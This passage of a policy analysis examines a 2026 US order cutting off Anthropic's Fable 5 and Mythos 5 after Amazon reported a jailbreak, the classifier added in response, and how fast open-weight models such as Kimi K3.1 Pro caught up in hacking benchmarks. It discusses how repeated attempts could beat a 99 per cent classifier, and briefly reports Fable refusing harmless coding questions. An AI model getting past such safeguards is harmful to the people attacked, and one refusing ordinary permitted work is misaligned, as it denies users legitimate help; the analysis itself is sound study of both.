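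Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. It gave other models the same task and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. At least eight other models, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anyone could download Kimi K2.7, so on this evidence the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that was hard to get.

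These retests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. Someone who can get Fable to search one codebase for flaws might try the same prompt on software so well defended that only a model as strong as Mythos would find any. Known flaws may also be easier for a model to spot, because its training data could have included descriptions of them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published results on harder targets that would let others check this.

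The government has offered less. Asked at the House committee about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, which he said was done by another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that its secretary considered inadequate.

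Anthropic's account of what Amazon found is the more convincing one, because it made specific claims that both Amazon and the government were in a position to contradict. It is still unknown whether the bypass could have led to something worse.

#### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic had a strong incentive to downplay the jailbreak. It had just filed confidentially to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and the government's ability to shut off its main product is a serious risk for new shareholders.

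Amazon's warning is more credible because the company stood to lose money from a shutdown. It is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute when the June order came out. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by naming it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had applied the supply-chain label to retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism, not to respond to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals panel in Washington has still allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude,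 and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider.

Those rulings concern a different department and a different decision, so they don't show why Commerce acted. According to the law firm Steptoe, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish". Hostility to Anthropic does not seem to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations that same month at the government's request. But the government made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it issued Anthropic an order after Anthropic had already launched.

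### Applying the statute's own test

Section 4817, as published on FindLaw, requires the government to consider three factors when identifying emerging technologies: how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control may affect its development in the United States, and how effectively the control will limit its spread abroad. The government might argue that these factors don't bind Lutnick's order, because it was a letter to one company and not part of that identification process. But Congress thought them relevant to this kind of control, and they are close to the questions anyone assessing nonproliferation has to ask.

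Whether the order could slow foreign development depends on which capability the government was trying to contain. China already had a model with public weights that could do everything in Amazon's report. No foreign developer was known to have a match for Mythos 5 in June 2026, so a control on that level of hacking ability had some purpose. However, Anthropic was already giving Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

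The order harmed American work while it lasted. Companies such as Legion lost a tool they had built on. The Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software before attackers did, lost access for at least two weeks. Some, both American and foreign, were still waiting on 30 June. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5, the model whose safeguards needed work, until 30 June. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting rule of this kind would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

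Effectiveness is best measured by the delay that the order caused:

| What the user wanted | Fastest route during the shutdown | Delay caused by the order |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw-finding in Amazon's report | Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model | None |
| Fable 5's other abilities, where no other model was as good | Waiting for Fable to return | Up to about 18 days |
| Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, for someone outside Glasswing | None known, before or after the order | None |

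The 18-day shutdown had some benefits. Nobody could search for a universal jailbreak of Fable during it, and if a hostile service was close to finding one, the shutdown slightly delayed its access to the model's full abilities. Chinese laboratories also could not collect Fable's answers for training. That may have mattered more, if Moonshot used Fable's answers to train Kimi K3, which it released only 15 days after Fable came back.

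But the order also took away defenders' strongest tool, so they could do less with the extra time. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models' safety, was among those cut off. If the order had let the Glasswing partners keep their access from the start, it would have delayed attackers just as long and given defenders a lead. The exemptions of 26 June came closer to this, but they covered only approved US organisations, and the government lifted the whole order four days later.

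The order was also impossible to evade only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality and so shut Fable off for Americans too. If it had kept Fable running for Americans, resellers could have rented, bought or stolen their accounts. Anthropic's own rules already barred the Chinese and Russian intelligence services that Lutnick named, but a Chinese state group got past those rules in 2025. A permanent ban on foreigners would probably have kept out the Canadian programmers at Legion, but delayed a well-funded intelligence service by only a few days.

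### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

The order did little to keep a capability from adversaries, but it was more effective as pressure on Anthropic, which worked with the government to train a new classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

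A block rate of 99 per cent is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, or 63 per cent

The real risk is lower. Anthropic gives 99 per cent as a minimum and says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. A hundred similar attempts from one account are also the sort of pattern it monitors for. The classifier is specific to one technique, which Anthropic says exposed only routine defensive work, and the next jailbreak may look quite different.

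With the improvement, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Steptoe's columnist, who had already seen Fable refuse dull questions about drug patents, found it "even touchier" after its return. Each of these refusals sends the user to a weaker model, and some of those users are fixing security flaws.

The government also got promises about future models. Anthropic said it would:

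- give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them;
- set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing;
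- work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing about how serious a jailbreak was without an agreed way to measure it.

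It is unclear how much of this resulted from the order. Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years and had let it examine Fable before the launch. The company describes its promises as partly a continuation of that work. On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary pre-release reviews lasting up to 30 days, and Anthropic might have offered early access under that scheme anyway. The new classifier is the clearest gain, since Anthropic evidently did not think the flaw justified taking Fable offline until it had to.

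Other companies also came under pressure to cooperate with a nominally voluntary scheme. The June executive order expressly created no licensing requirement, but when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI went along with the limited launch of GPT-5.6 but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

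Governments are right to want early testing of powerful models, but a private letter based on a doubtful reading of export law is a poor way to get it. The threat works only if a company believes that the government would carry it out and the courts would allow it, and the next company may sue. Shortly before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous release, provided the law protected companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a law could require the same tests without cutting off anyone's access because of their nationality.

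The government could make Anthropic add a classifier to Fable because Fable runs on computers that Anthropic controls, in a country where Commerce can prosecute the company. It could not compel Moonshot in the same way, by statute or by letter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests, and it needed no jailbreak. It also had no provider that Lutnick could send an order to.

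## Kimi K3 and the gap between open-weight and closed models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as a hosted service only, but promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Revoking access to a hosted model delays people only until the weights of an equally capable model are public, so the size of the gap between open-weight and closed models limits what revocation can achieve.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

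Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, can interpret images and can take in a million tokens at once. Each token passes through only part of the network, a design called mixture of experts. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, 104 billion parameters are active for each token, less than 4 per cent of the total. K3 therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, but all the weights must still be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

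Kimi K3's weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. Storing them on chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each takes at least 30 chips at 16 bits or 8 at 4 bits, and the user's text needs additional memory. A state agency or a large company can afford these chips, and a criminal gang could rent them or pay a hosting company for answers. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence that lets other companies run the model themselves, according to TechInformed.

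Smaller models are easier to run. Z.AI has published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits it takes up 160 gigabytes and would just fit on one such chip. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* argues that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night.

### The joint British and American assessment

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills while it was still available only as a hosted model. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

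ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to get through as many stages as it can. It has to crash the program, then read and write memory it shouldn't be able to reach, then take control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code and so take over the target.

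The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The closed models' average ExploitBench score comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Measure | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
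|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The number of complete attacks makes the gap look larger than it is at each step. Suppose every step had the same chance of success, p, and one failure ended the attack. The chance of finishing would be p^32:

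0.93^32 = 0.10

0.987^32 = 0.66

A model that succeeds at 93 per cent of steps would finish one attack in ten, and one that succeeds at 98.7 per cent would finish about two in three. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and models tend to get stuck at particular ones. But it shows how a modest improvement in the success rate per step can turn a model that rarely completes a long attack into one that usually does.

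Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the evaluators ran only a few tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. That is the right way to compare abilities, but it exaggerates the gap for an ordinary attacker, because the public versions of the closed models block many hacking requests. K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting either test.

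The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders or security software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it was given access and told to do so. Irregular, which ran its own copy of K3, found it strong on well-defined tasks such as forging certificates, and particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

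### How many months behind

Evaluators measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first closed model that did as well and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found that K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

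The research group Epoch AI measures the gap with its own index. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI says the later gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models usually lag further behind in hacking skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. It scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

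| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| General ability | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Long attacks on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
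| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | Best open-weight models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

#### Why the lag depends on the task

GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, probably because errors accumulate over many steps. Long attacks require planning and persistence as well as knowledge of hacking, and UK AISI could not tell which of these GLM-5.2 lacked when it got stuck. UK AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

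Developers also put more work into some skills than others. The large copying campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding, reasoning and software tools, so open-weight models may catch up faster in those areas than in understanding photographs. Public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because its developer can train for them. FutureSearch notes that CAISI, using tests that are less public, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind.

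The lag also depends on the date, because it grows every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind closed models in general ability when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. On 8 December, UK AISI reported that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

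One of the networks, Doing Life, has antivirus software running on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that UK AISI had disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but tested K3.1 Pro as released, that K3.1 Pro refused no requests, and that a successful attack cost about $42.

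Three successes in ten attempts is practically the same result as two in ten. The tests provide little evidence about the ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended software, which made the Mythos models famous. But the open-weight model had evidently caught up in attacks on company networks.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 145 days after the Commerce Department's June order against Mythos 5. Even if the order had stayed in force and nobody had evaded it, it would have kept this level of skill from a patient attacker for less than five months. Anthropic had released stronger models by then, and UK AISI thinks the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held", but the abilities that worried the Commerce Department in June are now partly available to anyone.

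Moonshot said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Either the curbs did little, or without them K3.1 Pro would have been better than Mythos 5 at these attacks. People who download the weights can also try to restore those abilities with further training.

### What a six-month lag is worth

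A lag in months doesn't show how much weaker the open-weight model is, since that depends on how fast the best models are improving. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A model six months behind can therefore handle tasks about a third as long:

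2^(6 / 3.6) = 3.2

The best public models could complete tasks of up to about 27 hours:

| Lag | Difference in task length | Longest task for the model behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 hours |
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 7 hours |

METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, so the figures are only a rough guide to hacking ability. If they do apply to hacking, a defender with the newest model has a considerable advantage over an attacker with the best open-weight one. But an attacker who only needs a model that can do eight-hour tasks gets one after six months, however far ahead the best models are by then.

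The ability also gets cheaper over time. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, which include any profit the company makes, and V4-Pro did much worse on long attacks. Still, this is the trend Toner described. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

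### Do open weights make revocation pointless?

*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, agreed with a warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By the newsletter's account, the agencies no longer believed it possible to limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers were already discussing on Russian-language forums how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2.

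The argument that attackers who lose API access can download a comparable open-weight model was premature when GLM-5.2 was the best one available. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models, and attackers could not yet download a model with Mythos-level skills. After K3.1 Pro, the argument is much stronger for skills at Mythos 5's level, though it doesn't apply to closed models better than Mythos 5. Hosted models will probably always have some abilities that open-weight models lack, but each will stay exclusive for only months.

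#### Patching before the open models arrive

Those months are useful if defenders have the better model first. For example, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for directing them. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index about six months later, but by then Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws that attackers might have used GLM-5.3 to find.

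But attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the user. Anthropic had similar results with Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though the Windows source code is secret.

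Defenders need enough time for hospitals and power companies to install a fix, not just for a programmer to write it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, which is about as long as the whole lag between closed and open-weight models. If an organisation installs updates only a few times a year, many new fixes at once could even make it less safe for a while.

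By late October, newly disclosed flaws were straining the people who respond to attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert asked whether he had underestimated the danger. He thought the disclosures marked when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, but he also saw the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working.

The Firefox case supports giving defenders early access more than it supports revocation. Mozilla had its lead because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before anyone else. Nobody had to lose access because of their nationality. Revocation adds to such a lead only when attackers are already using the hosted model and can't easily regain access, but they usually can through resellers. The June order temporarily reduced defenders' lead, because they lost access to Mythos 5 too.

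### Restricting the open-weight models

If open-weight models limit what revoking API access can achieve, governments may want to restrict them too. The argument for restricting them is that they are only a few months behind closed models in capability but much further behind in safety, as described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models drew open letters of opposition in July 2026.

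The US government had not banned these models by mid-October, as Zhou pointed out, and Congress was considering narrower bans on government use. A wider ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting Kimi and American businesses from using it, but it would not affect a hacker abroad who already has the weights or downloads them from a server outside the United States. It would also deprive American defenders of models they can run privately, adapt to their own systems and study. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

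To affect attackers, a restriction would have to apply to publication, and only Moonshot, its competitors or the Chinese government can impose one on the leading open-weight models. Raschka's figures give a rough estimate of the effect. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models in general ability, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had kept their best weights private, anyone relying on open models would have been about 84 days further behind. Stopping Chinese releases would roughly double the lag, but the problem would remain while Amazon and others kept publishing.

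#### Would Beijing stop the releases?

Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on open-weight models is "more politically exposed than is commonly assumed". The leading ones come from a single country, and its government could restrict them as the United States restricted Claude.

Beijing has reasons to ban Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Foreign criminals can use K3.1 Pro against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones. And if Chinese models overtook American ones, publishing the weights would help American companies catch up. But free models attract foreign users to Chinese companies, and the government wants cheap AI for its own manufacturers. While Chinese models are behind, a ban would mostly help their American competitors.

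A mandatory delay for testing therefore seems more likely than a ban, and Chinese developers have already begun to delay releases. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot waited about eleven days between announcing K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights.

Two weeks is much shorter than a lag of four to seven months, but it could help more than its length suggests if the testers warn software makers about what they find. A compulsory three-month delay would give defenders about as much extra time as keeping Chinese weights private altogether, at least until the next American release. Either measure would apply only to future models, because K3.1 Pro has been available to download since 4 November.

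## How allies responded to the June 2026 order

After the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied leaders complained about their dependence on American AI, but then mostly asked for more access to it. France promised money for its own AI industry. The European Commission negotiated for access to Mythos 5 over the summer and got it for one EU agency in September, after Anthropic had already released a newer version.

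### What leaders said

Three days after the order, on 15 June, leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) began a summit in Evian, France. The host, President Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they suddenly cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski add that he told the public that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight.

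Politicians outside government were blunter. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister running for president, on "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British companies were testing.

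IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out that Americans had lost access to the models too, and argues that the ban on foreigners came from the wording of US export law and was not an attempt to pressure Europe. That is probably right about the order itself, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the Commerce Department approved only American organisations when it let Mythos 5 return on 26 June.

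The European Commission avoided a public quarrel and pushed for closer cooperation, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The EU stood to lose the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it less than two weeks before the order. On 1 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic, but that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

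At the summit, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, argued for more suppliers. He told the leaders that democracies should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, since the United States and China now hold those two places. Japan's Sakana AI also attended. Japan was already one of the largest spenders on national AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its approach as funding selected domestic models and computing as a fallback while staying in global supply chains.

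### The trusted-partner proposal

On 17 June the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries outside the United States access to advanced American models. Macron had also discussed options directly with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

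Supporters presented the scheme as a way to beat China. Unnamed sources told The National (*G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026) that if Washington wanted to stop China catching up, it should let trusted partners exchange innovations. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Fortune (2026) that Macron was also using China as leverage against the United States, by reminding the Trump administration that Europe could work with others.

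Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and expected progress within weeks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the leaders and companies did not discuss the order itself and reached no firm conclusion. Both accounts may be accurate, because Macron could have argued for access in general without asking Trump to withdraw the order. The G7 planned a ministerial meeting for September to work on common standards.

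The United Arab Emirates wanted a say in the rules as well as access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that strategic partners should help decide how to control such technologies, so that they all apply similar standards and none has rules "imposed" on it.

In early July, after the order had ended, Axios reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models and that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again whenever it chose. Trump said the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way. His own officials had promised allies more in February, when the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a vision of supplying them with "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies".

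### Who got the models, and when

The idea of a list of trusted partners predates the order. The executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary pre-release reviews, provided for release to trusted partners, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A classified test determines which models qualify. RUSI contrasts this test with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when EU officials may demand to examine a model.

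The Commerce Department's list of 26 June gave neither the number of approved organisations nor the criteria for choosing them, as GovCon Wire noted. It covered the approved organisations' foreign staff. A German engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 to check the company's software, even though the German government could not use the model.

A few allied organisations may have kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview, during the order. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, some members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, could still use it.

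OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 after only a request from the administration (Fortune, 2026), so allies didn't even have a legal document to challenge.

Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 over the summer, announcing on 21 August that customers could use the model through its Claude Security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). But when Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, only a set of US organisations could use it at first, according to the technology site tbreak. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

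#### A hundred days for the EU's cybersecurity agency

On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to join Glasswing. ENISA got Mythos 5 around 10 September, about 100 days later. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1.

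The order was in force for only 18 of those days, but Washington caused more of the delay than that because Mythos 5 at first returned only for approved American organisations. The two sides also had to agree on how to keep the model secure in Europe. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the extent of Anthropic's own access to EU systems was another issue.

OpenAI was much quicker to give ENISA access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and ENISA had it within about a week. Both companies deal with the same US government, so Anthropic's own caution or the Commission's demands probably caused some of ENISA's wait for Mythos.

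The Commission also gained some leverage during the wait. From 2 August it could enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, and it had said it would use those powers to get Mythos if necessary. It hasn't said whether this helped.

#### Britain's special position slips

Britain had been in a better position than the rest of Europe. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body Anthropic allowed to assess the safety of the first Mythos model. The institute later tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

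In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release, although similar American organisations had access to it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The British government didn't criticise Anthropic. Its spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with the company and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is unclear whether the decision was Anthropic's alone or reflected its talks with Washington.

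Anthropic then released another pair of models in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is open to all users and that organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

| Who | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general customers, at home and abroad | Fable 5.2, from 9 November | Strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology |
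| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Mythos 5.1 from 1 September | The Commerce Department approved the June list without publishing criteria |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, from September | Defensive use only for Mythos 5, and no Mythos 5.1 at that time |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Tested Astra before its release, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| Other organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research | Mythos 5.2, by application from 9 November | Anthropic checks each applicant |

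Ordinary companies in allied countries have roughly the same access to AI models as they did before the order. Allied governments that want the least restricted model can often get it, but they get it later than American organisations and have no say in who qualifies.

### Weaponised interdependence

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponised interdependence" for a hub state's power over everyone who relies on its network. The state can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, and monitor what others send, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples are financial messaging and the internet.

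Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that deliver them. The June order closed a chokepoint. Because the order bound Anthropic, companies that used Claude through a big cloud platform lost access at the same moment as Anthropic's direct customers, and switching cloud providers would not have helped them.

The argument about Anthropic's access to EU systems concerned the panopticon effect. An agency that asks a hosted model to look for flaws in its network also shows the provider where that network is weak. Joining an access list protects an ally from being cut off, at least for a while, but doesn't prevent the provider from learning about these weaknesses. An ally that runs an open-weight model on its own computers addresses both risks.

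Farrell and Newman's theory also implies that coercion drives people to leave the network, and that they leave faster when it is repeated. Woodward and Rogoyski think the scramble for alternatives in June fits this. The evidence so far supports a weaker version, because allies looked for alternatives while tying themselves more closely to the United States. In late June, while the restrictions were still in place, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has an interest in saying this because it sells such alternatives, but the description fits what Europe did fairly well.

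The June order was also unusual as coercion because Washington asked its allies for nothing in return for ending it. Bargaining begins when a government restores access selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that, to keep their access, allies may have to limit technology cooperation with China or buy American equipment. The Emirates had already accepted American export conditions and limits on their dealings with China in exchange for a huge AI campus.

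Allies have leverage of their own. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies use this leverage to negotiate enforceable guarantees. This seems more realistic than threatening to leave, because the United States would also suffer from a long dispute over chip machines.

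### How much have allies built since June?

A real substitute for American AI costs money, so budgets are better evidence than speeches. But several of the programmes that people cite as responses to the order began before it:

| Measure | Date | Could the order have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investment phase of Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit | April 2026 | No |
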